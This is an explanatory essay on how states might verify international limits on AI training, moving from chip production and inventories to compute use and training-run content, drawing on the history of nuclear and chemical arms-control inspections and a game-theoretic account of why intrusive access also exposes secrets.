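# Staged verification of AI chips, chip factories and training runs

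## What would be verified, and in what order

In arms control, verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it, using evidence that party cannot easily fake. For most of the field's history, verification covered weapons and the plants that made them. Researchers now ask whether states could verify limits on artificial intelligence in a similar way, and whether inspectors would have to examine chip factories, the chips, or the computations that produce an AI model.

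Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, agree to declare every training run above a set size. A training run is the computation, often months long, that produces an AI model from data. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement of this kind. Both states continue developing AI, but they announce their large runs beforehand and accept monitoring of them, so each has warning of what the other is doing. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a breach. The agreement makes sense for two states that expect the race to continue and do not expect a small lead to last. A state that believes its lead could become permanent has little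 reason to sign, and Daley acknowledges that verification cannot create a shared interest where there is none.

No such agreement exists, but in September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational in mid-November.

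Before anyone can check a rule, somebody has to turn it into concrete claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this step for the US and China. In the example, the claims would be roughly these: these are all the AI chips we have, they are in these buildings, they did this much computing, and these are the runs that used it.

The "set size" also needs a unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The total above which a party must declare a run (or, in a stricter agreement, may not start it) is the compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that an agreement can also set the threshold as a speed, in FLOP per second. A speed describes a machine and a total describes a job, and the two are related by a simple product:

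total FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP per second × share of that rate achieved × seconds

A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day if it achieves 40 per cent of its rating. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach an illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 chips would reach it in about nine and a half months.

### From lithography machine to model

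Every large training run depends on a chain of physical goods. The chain starts with the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The machines go to chip factories, or fabs. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic, the circuitry that does the arithmetic. An AI chip, meaning a processor specialised for training and running large AI models, also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins the logic to the memory.

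Finished chips go into data centres, which have the power, cooling and network links that let thousands of chips work on one problem. To train a model there, a developer supplies code and data, and the training run adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The trained model is in effect a file of those numbers. Running it to answer questions or do work is called inference, and most chips that can do inference can also train models.

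The kind of evidence changes from stage to stage. Lithography machines are enormous and rare, but inspecting one reveals almost nothing about any particular model. The agreement is meant to control models, and anyone with access to a model can copy it, so timing matters too. Daley notes that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

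### Declarations and how to test them

Each side would begin by declaring what it holds or does, and inspections would then test the declaration. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. If a laboratory declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that actually used five times as much, the declaration is incorrect. If it declares that run accurately but omits another in a different province, the declaration is correct but incomplete, which still breaks the agreement.

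Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the inspector knows from the declaration where to look. To check completeness, the inspector has to show that nothing undeclared exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in the same way. For declared computing, a verifier has to establish that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that they have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. For undeclared computing, it has to establish that all the work done in known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

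States have traditionally looked for hidden sites using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence and need no help from the state being checked. Treaties between Washington and Moscow gave this spying a kind of legal protection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined a database of 33 arms control agreements and found ten clauses against interfering with the other side's technical means and seven prohibitions on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. For AI, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think these means can show broadly what a rival is doing, including its investment in chips and power supply, and can make it riskier to leave a site undeclared. They do not expect these means to give reliable, continuing knowledge of what the chips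 are computing, which requires the inspected party's cooperation.

### The four stages

Here, a stage is a level of verification defined by what inspectors look at. Later stages come closer to what the inspected party most wants to hide.

| What is inspected | What it can show | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Production stage: chip factories, their equipment and their output | How many AI chips come into existence, and whether any leave the factory unrecorded | Output and yields, possibly manufacturing methods |
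| Inventory stage: finished chips and the data centres that hold them | How much computing capacity a party has, and where | Sites and sizes of facilities, some of which may do military work |
| Use stage: the amount of computation and its general kind, without the work itself | Whether known chips did more large-scale work than the party declared | The pace of a laboratory's work, bottlenecks, how fast a state can mobilise its chips |
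| Content stage: the code, data and resulting model of a particular training run | Whether the run was what the declaration claimed, and whether the model has the required properties | The developer's most valuable secrets, unless the method of checking conceals them |

This order is meant to explain the subject and does not come from any treaty. It combines several proposals that divide the work differently. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three problems: getting every new chip into a monitored facility, finding hidden existing chips, and making sure monitored facilities follow the rules. Their division builds on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart would first locate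 the chips and then verify that the known ones are not carrying out a large run. The *Summary* of that work by MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, also lists the goal of certifying tests of what the finished models can do, which belongs to the content stage. For American export controls, Avellar and Grunewald separate the questions of where a chip is, who uses it and for what in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

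Chip production and inventories come first because, without those totals, later checks would cover only the training runs that a party chose to declare. Suppose a party declares one million AI chips. Nobody can search a whole country for more, but if factory and shipping records show that 1,050,000 chips went to that party, the verifier knows that 50,000 are missing. At the speeds assumed above, those 50,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. The factory total therefore limits how many chips a party can leave out of its inventory. The inventory, multiplied by time, limits how much computation can have taken place, and subtracting the declared jobs gives the maximum size of an undeclared run.

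The argument is weaker for chips that already exist when an agreement begins, because no inspector watched them leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the search for existing chips as a separate problem and expect it to matter mostly at entry into the agreement, as long as new chips are tracked successfully.

States need not take the stages in order. A developer could open a single training run to a content check even if no chip inventory existed, and the check would test the correctness of one declaration but not completeness. Some methods don't depend on the sequence. Baker and colleagues observe that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could expose a violation at any point and need little new technology, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Existing proposals also lean towards the later stages.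 Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight of them and found more attention to policing chips already under control than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

### Three meanings of "staged"

Verification can be staged by moving along the supply chain, by releasing information over time, or by making inspection gradually more intrusive. The four stages above follow the supply chain. Inspection tends to become more intrusive along the chain, so the three methods are easy to confuse, but they can produce different orders.

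Verification early in the chain can still be intrusive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors monitored production at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk by living beside it for thirteen years and watching every truck that left the gate. Photographing a data centre by satellite checks a much later stage of the chain, yet requires nothing from the people inside.

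The timing of disclosure is also a separate question. On the first day of an agreement, a state could hand over a commitment for each of its training runs, which come at the end of the chain. A commitment is a short cryptographic code that fixes a hidden statement, so that its owner can reveal it later but not alter it. The verifier would learn almost nothing about the content of the runs until the state disclosed it months or years later, on a schedule the parties had negotiated. Harack and colleagues list the length of this delay and how gradually to put the agreement into force among the political choices that states would have to make.

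Checks can also become stricter over time without covering anything new. To verify whether a data centre has hosted a training run above the threshold, the parties could rely on the operator's own reports in the first year, later fit tamper-detecting power meters, and later still send inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests starting with self-reporting or cryptographic audit trails, because sophisticated mechanisms inside the chips would take a few years to develop and spread. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly advises building an incomplete system first, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once there is political will.

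Scholars of older treaties already separate two of these dimensions. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements on six variables, with separate scores for the depth of inspectors' access and the number of phases in a weapon's life that verification covered.

### Why begin with hardware, and what a chip count leaves out

A model needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and most proposals start with the hardware because large training runs cannot do without it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief that gives its members' views and not the UN's, estimates that the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Hardware is also physical. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip is in one place at a time, and a large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling. Few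 firms make the chips, and TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the board. The board adds that this concentration is contested, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

There is also a diplomatic reason to focus on chips, because inspectors can count them and nations may be much more likely to form agreements around rules they can reliably verify, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips through the supply chain to hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Some of the tools may arrive without a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald describe checks on exported chips that could be in place within about a year, and think they could later help monitor international agreements. Harack and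 colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do.

A count of chips still does not show what a model can do. The same 100,000 chips can carry out one run above the threshold or thousands of small jobs below it. The chips are also dual use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast them with sarin, which has no civilian use, because one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Total training FLOP is a better guide to capability, since the most capable models tend to have the largest training runs, but MIRI calls it an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Daley adds that a model that reasons for longer at inference can gain new abilities without a new training run, and he describes the threshold as governing a warning indicator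 rather than capability itself. Baker and colleagues stress that even a perfectly verified limit could be the wrong one for the danger.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, makes the point much more forcefully. It argues that Washington and Beijing both made a category error in their AI policy statements of July 2025 by treating AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. The institute is right to warn against inferring capability from a chip count. Its objection is weaker against an agreement on declaring large runs, where the count is used more modestly, to limit how big a secret run could be. Inspectors can also measure two of the inputs the institute lists, computing power and chip factories.

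## How earlier arms control moved from simple counts to closer inspection

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear arsenals by counting things that satellites could photograph. Over the next four decades they opened missile bases and a few factory gates to each other's inspectors, and eventually let those inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. Meanwhile, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, extended its inspections from single reactors to whole countries. Proposals for AI draw on these histories, so it matters whether the early steps helped bring about the later ones or merely came before them.

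### From launchers to warheads

SALT I, the first of the agreements, limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. *1972 SALT I* (1972) barred both sides from starting new silos after 1 July 1972 and capped submarine launchers at the number in service or under construction. The two sides checked compliance by satellite. The Soviets had rejected inspections because they feared espionage, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and a dispute over inspections had already kept the 1963 test ban from covering underground explosions. SALT I prohibited interference with this monitoring and concealment from it, but under the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, neither side had to change its existing construction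 or assembly practices, so factories that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

The SALT I Interim Agreement did not open factories, missiles or warheads to inspection. Article IV (National Academies, *SALT I Interim Agreement*) also let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, so a party could swap a single-warhead missile for one with several warheads without changing its launcher count.

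The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the ban was total, inspectors had a simple test, since even one missile was a violation. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that 26 sites in the United States and Western Europe and 126 Soviet sites became open to inspection on 1 July 1988.

The factory at Votkinsk was harder to verify because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, canister and railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-25 had a third stage and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer. American inspectors living at the site could weigh and measure every railcar large enough to hold an SS-20 and X-ray the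 missile inside. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and look into its open canister, but they could not enter the plant. In return, Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

Nobody had experience of this kind of inspection, and the Soviets objected to the American X-ray machine, CargoScan. The Federation of American Scientists records that the two sides settled the dispute by changing how the machine operated, within the agreed terms. Gate monitoring, which researchers now propose for chip factories, continued at both plants until the treaty's inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001. The INF Treaty did not require the destruction of warheads, so a missile's owner could remove the nuclear device and keep it before destroying the missile.

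START I, which the two countries signed in 1991 and brought into force in 1994, capped long-range forces at 6,000 "accountable" warheads each. That required a warhead number, and neither side wanted the other to count every warhead on every missile. Negotiators had a way round this, which was to attribute a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile:

accountable missile warheads = sum, over all types, of (deployed missiles of that type × warheads attributed to that type)

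For existing missile types, the US State Department's *START Treaty* refers to a list of warhead numbers that the parties had agreed in advance. For a new type, the copy of the treaty kept by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, sets the number at the most reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) that the missile had carried in a flight test. Test flights therefore affected the count, and the parties exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test. Baker notes that START I banned encrypting or jamming these signals, apart from up to eleven exceptions a year.

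If the agreed number for a type was ten and a party deployed 50 such missiles, the treaty counted 500 warheads, even if each missile carried only four and the true total was 200. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors could look at the front of selected missiles, but only to make sure that none carried more than its attributed number. The rule overstated the number of warheads on the missiles and let the owner keep the actual number private.

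START I gave inspectors less access than INF in one respect. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet, *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, says that monitors stayed at Votkinsk but lost the right to take X-ray images. Instead, they measured canisters, looked inside them, and recorded a unique identifier on each missile that left. A treaty signed in 2002 had no verification measures of its own and relied on those of START I while START I was in force.

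New START, signed in 2010, replaced the attributed warhead counts for missiles with actual counts. Each side declared how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could choose a missile to check. Soft covers over the reentry vehicles let inspectors count them without learning their shape. The limits were 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Bombers still had an attributed count, which was one warhead each according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, although a bomber can carry many more. New START also ended gate monitoring at factories, reportedly because it had cost a lot and added little. The treaty therefore brought closer inspection of deployed warheads but less monitoring of production.

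### Why inspectors never reached stored warheads

No US-Russian treaty has ever counted warheads in storage. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) attributes this partly to strategy. Negotiators worried most about a sudden first strike, which depends on missiles, submarines and bombers that are ready to use. These are also large enough for satellites to track. Limiting them achieved most of what both governments wanted without restricting warhead stockpiles.

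Stored warheads are also hard to count because they are small and an owner can shield the radiation they give off. Fuller, in *Verification on the Road to Zero*, considers establishing the starting number of warheads arguably the most significant challenge, since states' own records of the plutonium and uranium they have produced are often imprecise. DeLand (2013), in *Future Verification Challenges for Nuclear Arms Reductions*, points out that counting stored warheads would bring depots, support sites and nuclear laboratories into the inspection system. Inspectors there would need to confirm that a container really held a warhead.

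That last question hardly arises for deployed missiles, because under a cap, passing off a dummy as a warhead only uses up the owner's allowance. But if a treaty gave credit for dismantling warheads, the owner could dismantle a dummy and keep the real warhead.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 to seek transparency about warheads in a START III treaty, but the effort failed. The technical work made more progress. Fuller describes a campaign at the American Pantex plant in which scientists measured the radiation from more than 30 warheads and components. They could distinguish all five warhead types in the sample, but identifying an individual warhead of a given type remained very difficult.

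Fuller also argues that much of the verification up to that point had been "for practice", because the remaining arsenals were so large that a modest error could not change the balance. Inspectors in the 1990s could tolerate a miscount that would be dangerous if each side had only a hundred warheads.

### The end of New START

New START's inspections ended long before the treaty did. The parties stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), it also halted the required data exchanges, although both governments said they were keeping to the numerical limits. In its last three years, the most intrusive treaty of the series depended largely on each side's own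 satellites and intelligence, as SALT I had.

Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides observe New START's limits for another year. The United States did not reply, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials objected that the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said the two countries had agreed on the need for quick talks. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

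On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and pledged dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they announced no concrete agreement. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it wants those two arsenals to shrink substantially before it accepts limits. No inspection system now covers any of the three arsenals.

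### Nuclear material: from one reactor to the whole state

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, track nuclear material instead of weapons. A mine produces uranium ore, a mill concentrates the uranium, an enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a reactor burns the fuel and produces plutonium. A state can divert material to a bomb at several of these stages.

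The first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they spread to other nuclear facilities, and after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 most states without nuclear weapons accepted comprehensive agreements. A state under such an agreement declares its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the accounts. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. It visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The interval is an estimate of breakout time, the time a party needs to reach the forbidden result once it decides to break the agreement.

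Nuclear inspections covered only the steps after mining and milling, partly because the major uranium producers opposed inspection of their mines and mills. Baker finds that states most resisted inspection of the supply-chain steps in which they led. Secret sites were a more serious gap. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find them, that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that nobody would accept inspectors with wide powers to search.

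After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon using secret facilities, some in buildings next to the declared ones. Under the existing safeguards, inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had no good way to check whether it was complete.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose template dates from 1997. A state that adopts it must also tell the IAEA about its mines, nuclear research that doesn't involve nuclear material, and factories for equipment such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know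 where to look. It is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared material or activities. For 2021, it was still evaluating this question in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

### The Iran deal and the chemical schedules

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers took supply-chain monitoring further. Iran agreed to let the IAEA track all its uranium ore concentrate (milled uranium ore) for 25 years. For 20 years, the agency would also monitor Iran's production and stocks of centrifuge rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders) and bellows (the flexible joints between them). Iran also had to report many of its nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body. Because both the uranium and the centrifuge parts were monitored, Iran would have needed a second, secret supply of each to build a secret enrichment plant.

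The monitoring did not last for its planned term. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra measures. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and ore concentrate. If inspectors miss two years of production, they can return and count new centrifuges, but they cannot work out from that count how many were made and moved in the meantime. A gap in monitoring would make a running total of AI chips unreliable for the same reason.

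The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets different inspection rules for three groups of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons, and inspectors check Schedule 1 facilities most closely. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, including one used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must declare it, and routine inspection starts above 200 tonnes. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3 plants and 48 hours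 for Schedule 2 plants.

All the schedules came into force together, so the convention shows how inspection can vary with risk, but not how it can tighten over time. It also handles dual use by classifying substances according to how much legitimate commercial use they have. That test would not distinguish one AI chip from another.

A state that suspects a violation outside the routine inspection system can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors may watch every exit of a site so that nobody removes evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to use such powers when a great power backs the suspected violator.

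### Closing the weapons sector and checking what leaves

Russia and the United States cannot accept inspectors throughout their weapons complexes, as Iraq eventually had to. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in the Russian nuclear arsenal, has proposed what he calls deferred verification for such states. The state declares how much weapons-usable material it owns. It draws a boundary around its weapons sector, including warheads and the plants that service them, and inspectors stay outside. Everything outside the boundary comes under ordinary safeguards, so no new material can enter the closed sector unnoticed. When the state dismantles warheads and sends the material out for disposal, inspectors measure it at the boundary.

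If a state declares 100 tonnes inside the sector and later sends out 30, inspectors can confirm the 30 but have only the state's word for the other 70. When the state says the sector is empty, inspectors go in, confirm that nothing remains, and compare the total they measured with the original declaration. A state that had understated its stock would have to keep the surplus hidden permanently or explain it when it came out.

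The method's main attraction is that it needs no access to warheads. Its main drawback is that for decades inspectors could not use it to learn whether the state was still building warheads from the material in the closed sector. A mismatch at the end might come from cheating or from the imprecise old production records that Fuller describes. Under Podvig's deferred verification, the figure is open from the start and checked later, whereas a sealed declaration conceals the figure itself until later.

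### How well the systems worked

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear verification for OpenAI's policy research team, covering the IAEA's safeguards, the US-Russian treaties and the bans on nuclear tests. In each of these three categories, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. Under comprehensive safeguards agreements without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. With the Protocol in force, it detected undeclared activities in Iran after inspectors found processed uranium particles at three sites. The international network of test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

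This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under each of the strongest systems. A system with only a 37 per cent chance of catching each violation, independently of the others, would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation of their ratified treaties, keeping far more weapons than allowed. Verification may have deterred them, or they may have had little reason to try. The record also omits any violations that were never discovered.

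Baker measured how well the systems detected violations, not how long they lasted. On the evidence so far, the US-Russian inspection systems were better at detecting cheating than at lasting through political disputes. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile 26 years after INF entered into force, and then withdrew from the treaty. START I and New START have both expired.

The database of Andersson Sundén and colleagues, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, covers 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and contains 99 compliance mechanisms. Bilateral treaties have the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and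 colleagues take this as support for a permanent body with continuous monitoring if many states join an AI treaty.

The figures come from a blog post that followed a two-day research event in April 2026. They describe what treaties provided for, so a clause that was never used can count as much as one under which inspectors went abroad every month. Treaty drafters also copy from other treaties, so the 99 mechanisms amount to far fewer than 99 independent cases. The published findings compare kinds of treaty and kinds of inspector, but not early treaties with later ones, so they cannot show whether weak systems grow into strong ones.

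### Did the early steps cause the later ones?

Baker argues that weaker verification systems helped stronger ones to follow. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear systems succeeded weaker ones, and argues that a limited start lowers the cultural and legal barriers to a stronger system. The order is beyond dispute, but it proves little by itself, because almost any institution that has grown was weaker at the beginning.

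The aftermath of Iraq gives better evidence, because the same failure led to two kinds of reform that moved at different speeds. The IAEA found that its agreements already gave it some of the powers it needed, including environmental sampling, and began to use them. The Additional Protocol needed each state's consent, took years longer and still does not apply everywhere. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the IAEA already had legal authority for the first kind of reform, but the Protocol also demanded more of states, which may also have slowed it.

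The US-Russian record also provides some support. Anderson and McDonald believe that years of inspections made both militaries comfortable with the closer access of New START. This is especially plausible for warhead counts, because inspectors had already looked at the fronts of missiles under START I for about fifteen years. New START mainly changed their task from confirming that a missile carried no more than ten warheads, for example, to counting how many it carried.

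The largest step in the series, the INF Treaty, fits the theory badly, because counting silos from space had given neither country practice in hosting inspectors. For fifteen years after SALT I, the superpowers relied on satellites alone to verify their limits on nuclear missiles. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 and the United States never ratified, added no inspections. INF then put foreign inspectors at factory gates around the clock. The Federation of American Scientists notes that neither country had any precedent for this. The change came from the Soviet leadership, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and reversed his country's resistance to inspections.

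Other weak verification systems never became stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them. The convention still has none. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, began with a full inspection system, although the only earlier global ban, on the use of chemical weapons in war, had no verification. Baker's review covers nuclear agreements, so it includes neither case.

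In these cases, experience and existing legal powers made later steps quicker once a crisis or a new leader had created demand for them. None of these cases shows an early step creating that demand, so the record only partly supports the claim that strong systems grow out of weak ones. States that wanted a staged agreement on AI would do better to write the powers for later stages into the first text than to count on gaining them through early success.

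## Why the access that gives assurance also exposes secrets

A state may refuse to agree to strong inspections even if it has no forbidden weapons to hide. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, with plans to restart them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed international inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it how Saddam's guards worked. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United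 States invaded in 2003.

### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating, which scholars often cite, doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Inspectors are cheap compared with an arms race, so states must have another reason for turning them away.

Their model has two states. One could arm itself in secret, and the other can monitor it and reward it for holding back. In each round, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. Leaving aside the discount that both states apply to the future, monitoring deters the attempt if:

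chance that cheating comes to light × reward lost ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from being armed − cost of arming

Cheating is exposed either when the new weapon appears or when the verifier detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Suppose an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round, and the verifier detects 70 per cent of the attempts that fail. The chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. Better monitoring raises this chance, so for any given temptation there is a minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It is higher for weapons that a state could build quickly or that would be decisive. For example, a total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because cheating on the ban would shift the balance of power further.

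There is also a maximum level of access. Inspectors learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point that government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The inspected party can foresee this and will refuse to allow that much access. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum access needed for assurance is no higher than the maximum.

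If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect. The other things inspectors see are therefore what block a deal. This result assumes that monitoring costs nothing and never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their findings, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because the verifier may punish a state that has complied. False alarms could be a serious problem with computing, since a burst of ordinary work might look like an undeclared training run.

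These numbers are invented for illustration. The verifier can have one of four levels of access and requires at least a 0.75 chance of detecting a violation. Exposure is the harm to the inspected party from everything else the verifier learns, measured in the same units as the agreement's benefit.

| Access level | Chance of detection | Exposure cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
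| 3 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20 |

If the agreement is worth 10 to the inspected party, level 3 is acceptable to both sides. If it is worth only 5, no level is, because the inspected party would accept only levels 1 and 2, which detect too little for the other side. If engineers then find a filter that hides unrelated secrets and reduces the harm from exposed secrets at level 3 from 8 to 4 without weakening detection, level 3 becomes acceptable to both sides again, even though the agreement is still worth only 5.

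Daley describes an agreement in which both states keep developing AI and only warn each other of large training runs. This agreement is probably closer to the 5 than to the 10. Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, and it spares neither state the expense of the race. But a state gains less by breaking a warning agreement than by breaking a ban, so the verifier might accept a lower chance of detection.

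### How well the history fits

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to track because factories that made commercial planes could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept count. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty did not want France to see what he called the "bareness of the cupboard" while it was relying on a British guarantee against Germany.

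The INF Treaty negotiations are the most useful case because the same two countries tried twice to limit the same missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants. In the second round, the Americans asked for intrusive monitoring at only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this arrangement, but both sides judged that the monitoring would detect enough of them.

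The Soviet reassessment had another cause, which fits the theory less well. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership concluded that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. The leadership's estimate of the harm from exposing secrets had rested partly on the military's claims, and it fell when the leadership stopped believing them. A laboratory or defence ministry that objects to AI inspections could also exaggerate the harm, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

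Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since states had other reasons to arm.
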